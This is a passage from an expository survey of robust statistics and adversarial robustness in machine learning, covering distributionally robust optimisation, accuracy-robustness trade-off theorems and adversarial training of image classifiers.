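| Ordinary average | 10% | 12 | 4 | 16 | 28 |
| Worst half | 20% | 14 | 16 | 20 | 24 |

Each method is best in the situation it was designed for. If the future resembles the records, either method raises the clinic's loss from 16 to 20. This increase is the insurance premium Huber described, and here it happens to be the same for two methods that protect against opposite risks. A clinic that chooses the wrong method for its situation has a higher loss than if it had used neither.

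Blanchet and colleagues show that for small φ-divergences, the worst expected loss is roughly the average loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation of the losses. The worst-case method therefore penalises models that do very well on some examples and badly on others. For the 12-minute slot, the average loss is 16 and the standard deviation is 24. Doubling the share of long appointments adds exactly half a standard deviation to the average loss, which gives the 28 in the table.

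Robust statistics can use almost the same formula with the inner maximum replaced by a minimum, so that the analyst picks the most favourable distribution near the data. Trimming does this by dropping suspicious points, while another version moves them. *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) penalises one long move less than many short ones. On simulated data, this moves the outliers back to the bulk and leaves the other points alone, and the fitted line is correct. With the more usual penalty, which is disproportionately large for long moves, good and bad points all shift towards each other and the line is wrong.

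### When the extreme points are people

The records do not show whether the two long appointments are typing errors or patients who need an interpreter. If they are patients, trimming their appointments from the data produces a slot half as long as they need, while fitting the remaining data perfectly. Worst-case optimisation would give these appointments more weight. Blanchet and colleagues give this as a reason to use it, because if a decision harms a minority, the adversary gives that minority more weight, which pushes the analyst towards a more equitable decision.

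If the clinic knows which group each patient belongs to, it can choose the slot length that minimises the largest average loss of any group. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) formalises this method as group distributionally robust optimisation. The method gives a slot of 15 minutes and a loss of 25 for both groups. Often, however, nobody has recorded the groups, and the analyst can use only the size of the losses.

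Real data can contain both errors and minorities. Suppose the clinic's records also include an eleventh appointment, entered as 200 minutes. The worst-half method now recommends a slot of about 45 minutes, which suits none of the patients. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) address this combination in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*. For ordinary losses, their method first trims the share ε of the data with the highest loss, then concentrates on the worst share α of what remains. If the clinic trims one record and takes the worst half of the other ten, the slot returns to 14 minutes. If it trims three, it also removes the patients who need more time, and the slot falls to 10 minutes.

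The method therefore depends on errors being more extreme than the minority's data, and on a good choice of ε. Kim and colleagues designed it mainly for survival analysis, which predicts how long patients live or machines last. On two standard survival datasets, it substantially improved results for the worst-off group and kept overall performance competitive.

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, prove a guarantee that covers both problems at once. An adversary replaces a fraction ε of the training data, and the conditions of use then move up to a Wasserstein distance ρ from the clean source. They require that a sensible method reduce to ordinary robust learning when there is no shift, and to ordinary distributionally robust optimisation when there is no contamination. Many earlier proposals fail at least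 one of these requirements. When the shift is set to zero, one such proposal becomes a version of the worst-share method, which Li and colleagues call "the opposite of robust estimation with data contamination".

Their solution applies to models that multiply each input feature by a weight and add up the results, with a convex loss whose slope never exceeds some limit ζ. For such models, an earlier theorem gives the worst expected loss exactly:

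average loss on the clean source + ρζ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the size of the vector of weights. Protection against shift thus becomes a penalty on large weights, which needs no adversary and gives no extra weight to extreme examples. Fitting the model still requires averages over the clean data. The algorithm estimates them at each step with a robust mean estimator of the filtering kind.

The resulting worst-case loss is within order √ε of the best possible, the same rate as for estimating the mean of data with finite variance. With 10,000 features and 5% contamination, the method needs on the order of 200,000 examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Li and colleagues describe this as the first rigorous guarantee with an efficient algorithm for contaminated training data combined with distribution shift. The guarantee covers logistic regression and support vector machines, but not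 neural networks, and it allows the shift to change the inputs but not their labels.

### What carries over from Huber

An engineering definition of robustness is close to Huber's three requirements. In *Robust Processing and Learning*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) call a decision robust if its cost stays within two limits. First, when conditions differ from the true ones by at most ε, the cost may exceed the best attainable cost by no more than l × ε, for some number l. Second, the cost must stay below a ceiling t over the whole range of conditions considered. The limit l × ε corresponds to Huber's second requirement, and the ceiling to his third. The definition also covers his first requirement, at least approximately, because it compares the decision's cost with the best attainable cost. Wang and colleagues note that without this comparison a decision could be perfectly stable and still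 perform badly.

The clinic's slots show how these numbers differ. Each extra percentage point of long appointments adds 1.0 to the loss of the 10-minute slot, 0.6 to that of the 12-minute slot and 0.2 to that of the 14-minute slot. If every appointment became long, the losses would reach 100, 64 and 36. These maximum losses assume that no appointment lasts more than 20 minutes. A two-hour emergency would give the 14-minute slot a loss of over 11,000. A guarantee over a stated range does not cover conditions outside it, and the third requirement mainly concerns those conditions.

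The table compares Huber's theory with the case of a learned model whose conditions of use change.

| Huber's theory | Learned model in changed conditions | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed model: a formula, such as the normal distribution | The source of the training data, known only through the sample | Analogy |
| Neighbourhood: all mixtures with a fraction ε from elsewhere | All distributions within distance ρ of the training data | Theorem, once someone has chosen the distance and ρ |
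| Small deviation: a little contamination, hard to detect | A shift inside the neighbourhood | Theorem for linear models with suitable losses; limited certificates for some neural networks |
| Large deviation: contamination near the breakdown point | Inputs outside the neighbourhood, such as a picture of a knee | Analogy |
| Catastrophe: an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth | A harmful output, depending on how people use it | Analogy |

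The theorem for small deviations can give usable limits on the loss. If a linear classifier's loss has a slope of at most 1 and its weight vector has size 2, a shift of distance 0.1 can raise its expected loss by at most 0.2. For the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, the expected loss is also an upper limit on the error rate. So if the expected loss was 0.1 before the shift, it is at most 0.3 afterwards, and the classifier still gets at least 70% of inputs right after any shift of up to that distance.

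No comparable result exists for the picture of a knee. An analyst could enlarge ρ until the neighbourhood included it, but the model would then have to guard against a vast number of other distributions at the same distance, and would lose accuracy on ordinary scans. Having the model decline to answer usually reduces that accuracy less.

### Can anyone write down the assumed model?

Huber's theory starts from an assumed model, written as a formula. Nobody can write such a formula for a general-purpose language model, because its users may ask it anything, and without one it is unclear what a small deviation would deviate from.

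Distributionally robust optimisation offers a partial answer by using the training data in place of the formula. This works for the X-ray classifier, whose training scans are a fair sample of its intended use. The text that a language model learns from is not a sample of the requests it will receive, so a distance measured from that text has no obvious meaning. Developers could instead measure from a collection of real requests, but the guarantee would then cover only similar requests.

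Huber would probably have found the objection less damaging than it looks, because he never regarded the assumed model as true. He wrote in 2009 that models are simplified approximations, and that a model may pass a statistical test and still be inadequate, or fail one and still be adequate for its purpose. He also proposed an informal definition of robustness that needs no neighbourhood: "Uncertain parts of the evidence should never have overriding influence on the final conclusions." He meant this to cover doubtful data, models and prior beliefs, and even vagueness about the loss.

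The rule gives sensible advice in the clinic's case, although the two methods disagree there. If the long records may not be genuine, they should not determine the slot, and the analyst should trim them. If the records are sound but the future mix of patients is uncertain, the doubtful part is the ratio of eight to two. With a 15-minute slot, the expected loss is 25 whatever the ratio, so the doubtful part has no influence. The analyst has to decide which part of the evidence is doubtful without help from the rule.

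The rule also doesn't specify how much influence is too much. Huber suggested choosing the least informative model within the range of uncertainty, but admitted that this is hard to do beyond simple problems such as estimating a centre. For a language model, the rule is a design principle. One could reasonably apply it to a system that changes its answer because of a single unverified web page, but no theorem establishes how much the answer may change.

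Operators can sometimes avoid the problem by adapting. Wang and colleagues distinguish robustness, where a fixed design tolerates uncertainty, from adaptivity, where the system reduces uncertainty by observing current conditions and adjusting. If the second hospital can label a few hundred of its own scans, retraining the classifier on them may be better than preparing it in advance for every possible scanner. Robustness matters most when such data are missing or arrive too late.

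### Does distance track harm?

The other objection is that two shifts of the same size can have very different effects. If every appointment at the clinic takes one minute longer, the Wasserstein distance from the original distribution is 1, and the loss of the 12-minute slot rises from 16 to 17. If instead 1% of the appointments go from 10 minutes to 110, the distance is again 1, because the average change is one minute, but the loss rises from 16 to 112. An adversary could make the loss arbitrarily large without exceeding that distance by moving fewer appointments further.

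The squared loss is part of the problem. If the clinic counts the minutes of error without squaring them, neither change can raise the average loss by more than 1. Li and colleagues restrict the slope of the loss for this reason, and Huber's clipping of large deviations similarly limits the influence of a reading.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the neighbourhood more directly, measuring the distance to a distribution by how much it changes the losses of the decisions under consideration. A shift that changes none of those losses counts as no distance, however large it is by other measures. With N observations, the radius needed to cover sampling error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, without the usual slowdown for data with many dimensions.

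This deals with the difference between distance and loss, but loss can still differ from harm. A loss that counts every wrong label equally treats a missed pneumonia like a false alarm. Hospitals can give the missed case more weight, but they may not agree on how much more, and the protection is only as good as the weight they choose. Huber's rule includes vague losses, which suggests checking whether a different weight would change the choice of model.

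Others would rather restrict which features a model may rely on. Suppose the first hospital's portable scanner, used mainly for very ill patients, leaves a small mark on each image. The mark predicts pneumonia there, so using it raises clean accuracy, but it may predict nothing at the second hospital. The cloudy areas that pneumonia produces in the lungs predict it at both hospitals. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in a position paper, *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*. They say that any feature that predicts the label can improve accuracy on the training distribution, while robustness requires features that keep predicting it when conditions change. A model that relies on causal features doesn't use the incidental ones, which often lowers its clean accuracy somewhat, but it doesn't need protection against every distribution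 within some distance.

Binkyte and colleagues illustrate the idea with synthetic data on whether patients return to hospital within 30 days. In these data, laboratory results affect the risk of return, while recording artefacts that differ between hospitals only appear to affect it. One method used the full causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, to exclude irrelevant variables. Another used only partial causal knowledge but was trained on data from several hospitals, and it performed better than the first at a hospital held out of training. This is encouraging because a full causal graph is rarely available, but the result comes from one simulation built to show the effect clearly.

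Relying on causal features also replaces one design assumption with another. Someone must supply a causal graph, which may be wrong, or gather data from enough different environments to reveal which features are incidental. If every hospital in the training data uses its portable scanner for the sickest patients, the scanner's mark will look like as stable a predictor as the cloudy lung, and the model will learn to use both.

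## Theorems on classifiers: when accuracy and robustness must conflict

The scanner's mark in the X-ray example raised accuracy at one hospital and was useless at the next. Researchers who study adversarial attacks have proved theorems about similar situations. These concern Huber's first two requirements, which here are clean accuracy and robustness to small changes. Depending on what is assumed about the data, the theorems show either that no classifier can be both very accurate and robust or that a perfect one exists.

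Part of the disagreement is about what "robustness" means. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (Nana Liu, 2026) distinguishes robust accuracy from stability, which is the share of answers, right or wrong, that a perturbation leaves unchanged. A classifier that calls every scan healthy is therefore perfectly stable. Suppose there are two equally common labels, and a perturbation is as likely to flip a wrong answer as a right one. With accuracy A and stability S, the accuracy after the perturbation is AS + (1 − A)(1 − S), since a wrong answer that flips becomes right. For A = 94% and S = 90%, this is 85.2%. If an attacker flipped the same share of answers but chose only right ones, it would be 84%. The theorems below concern robust accuracy.

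### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes hypothetical data with two equally common labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

With p = 95%, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, hardly affects the strong feature, which is +1 or −1, but can move the mean of the weak features' average from 0.03y to −0.03y. A classifier that relies on the average then falls from 99.9% accuracy to 0.1%, while one that uses only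 the strong feature stays at 95%.

No cleverer classifier can combine the two advantages. The theorem states that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

pδ/(1 − p)

against this attack. The proof rests on the fact that the attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label. An attacked example whose strong feature is right therefore looks just like a clean example whose strong feature is wrong. In both cases the strong and weak features disagree, and the classifier has to side with one or the other.

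Let a be the probability that the classifier follows the strong feature when the two features disagree, and b the probability that it contradicts both when they agree. On clean data the features disagree with probability 1 − p, and following the strong feature is then a mistake, so the error rate is (1 − p)a + pb. Under attack they disagree with probability p, and following the strong feature is then correct, so the accuracy is pa + (1 − p)b. Since p is at least one half, this accuracy is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error rate. The clean error rate is at most δ, so the accuracy under attack is at most pδ/(1 − p).

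When p = 95%, the features disagree on 5% of clean data. A classifier that is 99% accurate can be wrong on only 1% of clean data, so it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of those disagreements. Under attack the features disagree 95% of the time, so the classifier's accuracy is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%.

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
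| 96% | 76% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |

Collecting more data would not change these figures, because the theorem covers every classifier, including one whose designer knows the distribution exactly. The training method does determine which end of the table a model reaches. For a standard kind of linear classifier, Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy if η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 97.5%. Adversarial training gives clean and robust accuracy both equal to p.

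Accuracy and robustness can conflict even without a feature that is sometimes flatly wrong. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified version of the network behind language models, which classifies new points from labelled examples in its input. When the two classes are normally distributed, adversarial training leaves the network strictly less accurate on clean inputs than the best classifier, even with unlimited data, because the best weights under attack differ from the best weights on clean inputs.

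The theorem gives no general figure for the loss, which can be tiny. Suppose there are two features with means y and 0.2y and standard deviation 1, and an attacker can shift each by 0.2. The best clean classifier uses both features and scores 84.6% on clean data and 78.4% under attack. The best robust classifier ignores the weak feature and scores 84.1% on clean data and 78.8% under attack. Robustness here lowers clean accuracy by half a percentage point, which would be hard to notice in practice.

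Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in real images. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens in MNIST, a standard digit dataset. If an attacker can change each pixel by ε, a pixel is worth using only if its correlation with the label is at least about ε. As predicted, the ordinary classifier gave weight even to weakly correlated pixels, while the adversarially trained one ignored those below a threshold. They then trained ordinary classifiers on only the most strongly correlated pixels. As they added more weakly correlated pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

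They also trained neural networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 92.2% and a robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training against changes of 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels out of 255 lowered clean accuracy to 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6%, and gave robust accuracies of 69.9%, 57.8% and 41.9% against attacks of the same sizes. Mixing unaltered images into the training recovered some clean accuracy but usually lowered robust accuracy by a similar amount. These results fit the theorem, but other causes could produce the same decline. The experiment on fives and sevens is closer to a test of the mechanism, though it covers only a linear classifier and one pair of digits.

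Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST. With so few images, it works like extra data because it teaches the model to ignore changes that should not matter. The benefit shrank as the number of images grew, and past some point adversarial training lowered clean accuracy.

### Classes that lie far apart

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, argue that an accurate and robust image classifier must exist, because people classify images accurately and hardly notice the changes that attackers make to photographs. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument and replied that on some benchmarks people are less accurate than the best models, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore.

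Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue for the existence of such a classifier by measuring distances. They call data r-separated if any two examples from different classes lie at least 2r apart, and they prove that r-separated data always have a classifier that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to changes smaller than r. The classifier measures the distance from an input x to the nearest member of each class and picks the class with the smallest distance:

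g(x) = the class i that minimises dist(x, X⁽ⁱ⁾),

where X⁽ⁱ⁾ is the set of all possible inputs in class i. An unaltered cat picture is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from everything else. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from the cats and more than r from every other class, so the label stays the same.

Yang and colleagues then measured the separation in four image collections. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

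| Collection | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between classes in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The theorem requires the distance to be more than twice the attack size, or more than 0.062 for CIFAR-10. All four datasets meet this condition after the removal of a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They add that the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues applies only to attacks of at least 2η, and that its data are not separated, because normal distributions are unbounded and so the classes overlap.

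The measurements are weaker evidence than they look, because wide separation in a sample can't rule out conflicting features. The theorem concerns all possible images, while Yang and colleagues measured a finite sample, as they acknowledge. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two examples differ substantially in at least one dimension. If someone drew 50,000 examples from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, with 10,000 weak features, the closest pair with opposite labels would be about 4 apart, against an attack size of 0.06. That sample would pass the separation test far more easily than CIFAR-10 does, yet no classifier for the distribution is both 99% accurate and robust.

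Even when the perfect classifier exists, it may be impossible to learn. The construction uses the distance to every possible cat picture, but a learner has only the cat pictures in the training set. A new picture of a cat may be closer to a training picture of a dog than to any training picture of a cat.

Yang and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the test images themselves to show that such networks can represent a suitable classifier. These networks reached 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. This proves that suitable network settings exist for those images, but the networks may have memorised the images. When the researchers trained a network adversarially in the normal way, it classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 43.5% of attacked test images. Its clean accuracy on the test images was 83.5%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary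 training.

They attribute the gap to training methods that generalise poorly, and they tested dropout, a common remedy that switches off random parts of the network during training. On SVHN, with a variant of adversarial training called TRADES, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Both measures improved, which shows that some of the original loss was avoidable, though the figures come from single training runs. Part of the gap remained, as ordinary training with dropout had a clean accuracy of 96.7%.

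*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) gives a theoretical reason why networks may fail to classify new points robustly even when the classes are separated. A network needs at most on the order of N × d parameters to classify N training points robustly, where d is the number of input values, but the number it needs to classify new points robustly may grow exponentially with d. If the data lie near a surface with only k dimensions, the number grows exponentially with k instead, which is much smaller but can still be enormous.

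In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (October 2026) give a more favourable result that doesn't require separated classes. They study how far robustness moves the boundary between two classes away from the boundary of the most accurate classifier. If the family of classifiers is rich enough, the greatest displacement is of order ε for an attack of size ε, or of order √ε when the ideal boundary is less regular, so a small attack requires only a small displacement. The number of answers this changes depends on how much data lies near the boundary. In the example with 10,000 weak features, nearly all the data lies within 0.06 of it.

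### When the learner fills the gaps badly

Raghunathan and colleagues found another source of conflict in a problem where a perfect robust model exists and every label is correct. Each input has three features, and the target is a weighted sum of them with true weights (1, 0, 1). The training set contains one example, the input (0, 0, 1) with target 1. Many weight vectors fit this example, and the learner chooses the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is (0, 0, 1).

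We now add a variation of that input, (1, 1, 0), which also has target 1. The learner's current weights predict 0 for it. To fit both examples, the first two weights must add up to 1, and the smallest choice is one half each, which gives new weights of (½, ½, 1). The learner now predicts the variation correctly and its first weight has improved, but its second weight, which was right before, is now wrong.

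Whether this helps depends on how much the features vary in ordinary inputs. If they are independent with mean 0 and mean squares λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, the expected squared error is λ₁ times the squared error in the first weight, plus the same for the others. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10, the error before the addition is 1 × 1² = 1. Afterwards it is 1 × (½)² + 10 × (½)² = 2.75. A correctly labelled example has nearly tripled the error on ordinary inputs. For general true weights θ₁ and θ₂ with a positive sum, the error rises exactly when

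λ₂(θ₁ − 3θ₂) > λ₁(3θ₁ − θ₂).

The cause is the preference for small weights, which treats all three features alike even though mistakes in the second weight matter ten times as much as mistakes in the first. Extra examples with correct labels could never do harm if the features varied equally, or if there were enough examples to determine every weight.

The remedy is robust self-training, a method from earlier work. A developer first trains an ordinary model and uses it to label a large number of unlabelled inputs, then trains a robust model on all the data, so that it resists perturbations but otherwise stays close to the ordinary model's answers. The unlabelled inputs show which features vary most, and hence where departing from the ordinary model would hurt accuracy.

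In the example, the robust model's first and second weights must still add up to 1. Self-training picks the pair that meets this condition and whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to those of the ordinary model. It minimises θ₁² + 10θ₂², which gives weights of 10/11 and 1/11. The error on ordinary inputs is then 1 × (1/11)² + 10 × (1/11)² ≈ 0.09, compared with 1 for the ordinary model. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled inputs, the method never has a larger error on such inputs than the ordinary model. This holds because the true weights satisfy the robustness constraints, so moving from the ordinary model to the nearest point that satisfies them cannot increase the distance to the true weights.

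They tried the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images and attacks of up to 8 brightness levels.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial with self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Ordinary with self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |

Self-training improved both measures and recovered more than half, but not all, of the lost clean accuracy. Ordinary training also improved when it used the same unlabelled images. The theorem's guarantee therefore did not fully hold for neural networks. When the perturbations were rotations and small shifts of the image, robust training raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and self-training raised it to 95.8%.

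If a shortage of data causes the conflict, the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as the data grow. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same group, demonstrated this with simulated points whose true relationship is a staircase. Most of the points lie at the centres of the steps, where a straight line fits them. With 40 examples, ordinary training found the line and did well, while robust training produced a staircase with badly placed steps. With 25,000 examples, the robust model had the smaller error. On CIFAR-10, the gap between ordinary and adversarial training narrowed as the group used more of the training images.

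This conflicts with the report by Tsipras and colleagues that adversarial training begins to hurt as data grow. The results on MNIST directly disagree, since Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered the clean error. They attribute the difference to a better starting point for the optimisation. For CIFAR-10, they describe theoretical work by Min and colleagues that may reconcile the findings. In that work, the gap under a weak attacker widens and then narrows as data grow, disappearing with unlimited data, but it remains if the attacker is strong enough to change the true answer. Subsampling a collection of 50,000 images shows only part of such a curve, and extending it to a much larger dataset is guesswork.

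### How much more data robustness needs

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues study how many examples a learner needs to reach good robust accuracy. In their main model, each class is a cloud of normally distributed points in d dimensions, with one cloud centred at θ and the other at −θ. The coordinates of θ are about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4). Although the noise is larger than the signal in every coordinate, there are so many coordinates that a single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy.

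With d = 10,000 and σ = 5, the learner uses its one example as an estimate w of the centre and classifies new points by the sign of w·x. The signal in w·x is about 10,000 and the noise about 2,550, so clean accuracy is above 99.9%. An attacker who may change each coordinate by 0.5 can reduce w·x by half the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates. Because w is mostly noise, that sum is about 40,700, so the attacker can subtract more than 20,000, twice the signal, and robust accuracy is close to zero. Averaging ten examples makes w less noisy, which reduces the attacker's effect to about 7,500 and raises robust accuracy above 99%.

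In general, the learner needs ε²√d examples, up to a constant factor, for an attack of size ε. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, robust accuracy is no better than guessing. After so few examples, the learner's best estimate of every coordinate of θ is smaller than ε, so the attacker can subtract this estimate from the input. This removes all the information the learner has about the difference between the classes.

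The attacker in this proof applies the same shift to every member of a class, so the bound also covers distribution shift. If the class centres move by ε in each coordinate between training and use, a learner needs about √d times as much data to reliably handle the worst such shift. At least in this model, the same theorem therefore limits how well a learner can meet the second requirement, both for small changes to individual inputs and for small shifts in the distribution.

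How much extra data robustness needs depends heavily on the distribution. In a second model, every feature is +1 or −1, like the nearly black-and-white pixels of MNIST. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness. But rounding each feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 before classifying removes any attack that changes each feature by less than 1, and a single example is then enough to learn a robust classifier. In experiments, adding a similar thresholding step to a neural network greatly reduced the data it needed for robustness on MNIST. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many values. On SVHN, clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

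A robust classifier may need less labelled data than the theorem implies. Real images may be less noisy than the model assumes. The bound also applies only to a method that must work for nearly every possible θ, so a designer who builds in correct knowledge about images can need less data. The extra examples may not need labels. *Robust Alignment* (2026) combines the theorem with a result by Alayrac and colleagues to show that on the order of √d unlabelled points can close the gap. For CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 values, √d is about 55.

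This conflict disappears with unlimited data, but some of it may remain at any realistic sample size. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (November 2026) studies how fast errors can fall with more data, for a broad class of distributions. For a range of attack sizes, no classifier can learn both clean and attacked inputs at their best guaranteed rates. Allowing a larger clean error reduces the part of the robust error that the attack causes.

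### How many more parameters

A model can also be too small. In 2021 Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved what they call a universal law of robustness. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in a model's output and the change in its input. A small L means that small perturbations have small effects. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n noisy training examples in d dimensions better than the true relationship itself does, which means that it has fitted some of the noise. Then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

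L ≥ √(nd/p).

A model ordinarily needs about n parameters to fit n examples. With p = n, the law gives L ≥ √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10. For L to be of order 1, p must be about nd, or 154 million for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

The law assumes isoperimetry, a property of high-dimensional normal distributions and some others, under which any smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. The probability that a single smooth function matches the noise in n examples is therefore tiny, of order e^(−nd/L²) up to a constant in the exponent. A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p functions that differ noticeably, so one of them is likely to match the noise only if p is at least about nd/L². This means L must be at least about √(nd/p), which is the law.

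*A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) extends Bubeck and Sellke's law from squared error to a large family of losses that includes the usual ones for classification. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption about the distribution and finds that on the order of n parameters may then be enough. For arbitrary data within a bounded region, the remaining lower limit on L is of order n^(1/d), which is 1.004 for 50,000 images with 3,072 dimensions and so rules out almost nothing. How many parameters robustness requires on real images therefore depends on whether they resemble high-dimensional noise, and most researchers believe they have much more structure than that.

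*The Cost of Robustness* (2025) studies a weaker condition than smoothness everywhere, which requires only that each label stay constant within a given radius of its training point. It counts the parameters a network needs to meet this condition and label all N training points correctly. When the radius is small compared with the distance between classes, the network needs about √N parameters, no more than it needs to memorise the labels without robustness. The number grows as the radius approaches the distance between classes.

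Both the law and this count concern the training examples. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the law to robust accuracy on new inputs, a question Bubeck and Sellke left open. Part of the argument concerns a model that fits noisy training targets perfectly. A perturbation of size ρ can change the model's output by at most Lρ, so its robust training error is at most (Lρ)². On new inputs, its error cannot be lower than the variance of the noise, σ². The robust error therefore rises by at least σ² − (Lρ)² between training and test. With σ² = 0.10, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the rise is at least 0.09. A larger network can thus be smooth and still be inaccurate on new inputs under attack.

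### Four causes of the trade-off

These theorems describe four causes, and they respond differently to more data and larger models.

| Cause | Where a theorem shows it | Effect of more data | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting features | Tsipras and colleagues | None | None |
| Too little data | Schmidt and colleagues | Removes it | None |
| Too small a model | Bubeck and Sellke; *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* | Can make it worse, since there is more to fit | Removes it, but the size may be impractical |
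| Unsuitable learning method | Raghunathan and colleagues | Removes it once the data leave nothing to guess | None by itself, and it may leave more to guess |

More data and larger models together would remove every cause of the trade-off except conflicting features. A better learning method can also help sooner than more data would, as self-training and dropout did. If features conflict, developers can only choose how much clean accuracy to give up, or restrict what the attacker can change.

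For CIFAR-10, the evidence points mainly to data and method. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that correctly classified essentially every attacked training image but only 47% of attacked test images. The network was evidently large enough to fit the training set, though it may have been too small to generalise robustly. Adding unlabelled images then improved both clean and robust accuracy, which would be impossible if the model had already reached the limit imposed by conflicting features. Some loss of clean accuracy remained after self-training. This could be because some features do conflict or because the dataset is still too small, and none of these experiments separates the two explanations.

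Tsipras and colleagues proved that a severe conflict is possible by inventing a distribution and choosing p, η and the attack themselves. Nobody knows the corresponding quantities for photographs or chest X-rays, and a sample doesn't reveal them, as the separation test showed, so the theorem cannot settle whether such a conflict exists in real data. The size of the trade-off is equally uncertain. Depending on the distribution, gaining one point of clean accuracy can lower robust accuracy by 19 points, by about one point, or not at all. The bounds on data and parameters also omit constants, so they describe how a requirement grows but not how many images or parameters a developer needs.

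Like the guarantees for distribution shift, these theorems barely address the third requirement. The perfect classifier of Yang and colleagues would still label a picture of a knee "healthy" or "pneumonia", depending on which kind of chest picture was closer, however far away both were.

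## Controlled training experiments on image classifiers and Go programs

Training experiments can help show which of the four causes of the trade-off operate in real data. A researcher can change the method, the data or the network while holding the rest fixed, and measure clean and robust accuracy. Most of the experiments below use the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, with attacks that may change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. The board game Go offers a different test, since the best programs already play better than any human.

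### Adversarial training step by step

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to reduce its loss on the training images. Adversarial training instead reduces the loss on the worst permitted alteration of each image:

min over θ of E[ max over δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here f_θ is the network, x is an image, y is its label and δ is the change to the pixels. The problem has the same nested form as distributionally robust optimisation, but it limits the change to each image separately rather than the average movement.

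For some simple models the inner maximum has an exact formula. Yu (2025), in *Robustness*, a set of lecture slides, gives the case of linear regression. If an adversary may move each feature's column of values by a distance of up to λ, the robust problem is the same as ordinary regression (with the error measured as a distance) plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute weights. Neural networks have no such formula, so the algorithm has to search for a damaging δ. The usual search, projected gradient descent, works as follows:

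1. Add a small random change to the image, within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient, which shows for each pixel whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any pixel that has gone past the limit, and return to step 2.

The search commonly takes ten steps of 2 brightness levels each. A pixel with an original value of 100 may end anywhere between 92 and 108. Ten steps cover 20 levels, so the search can move the pixel from any starting point in that range to either end.

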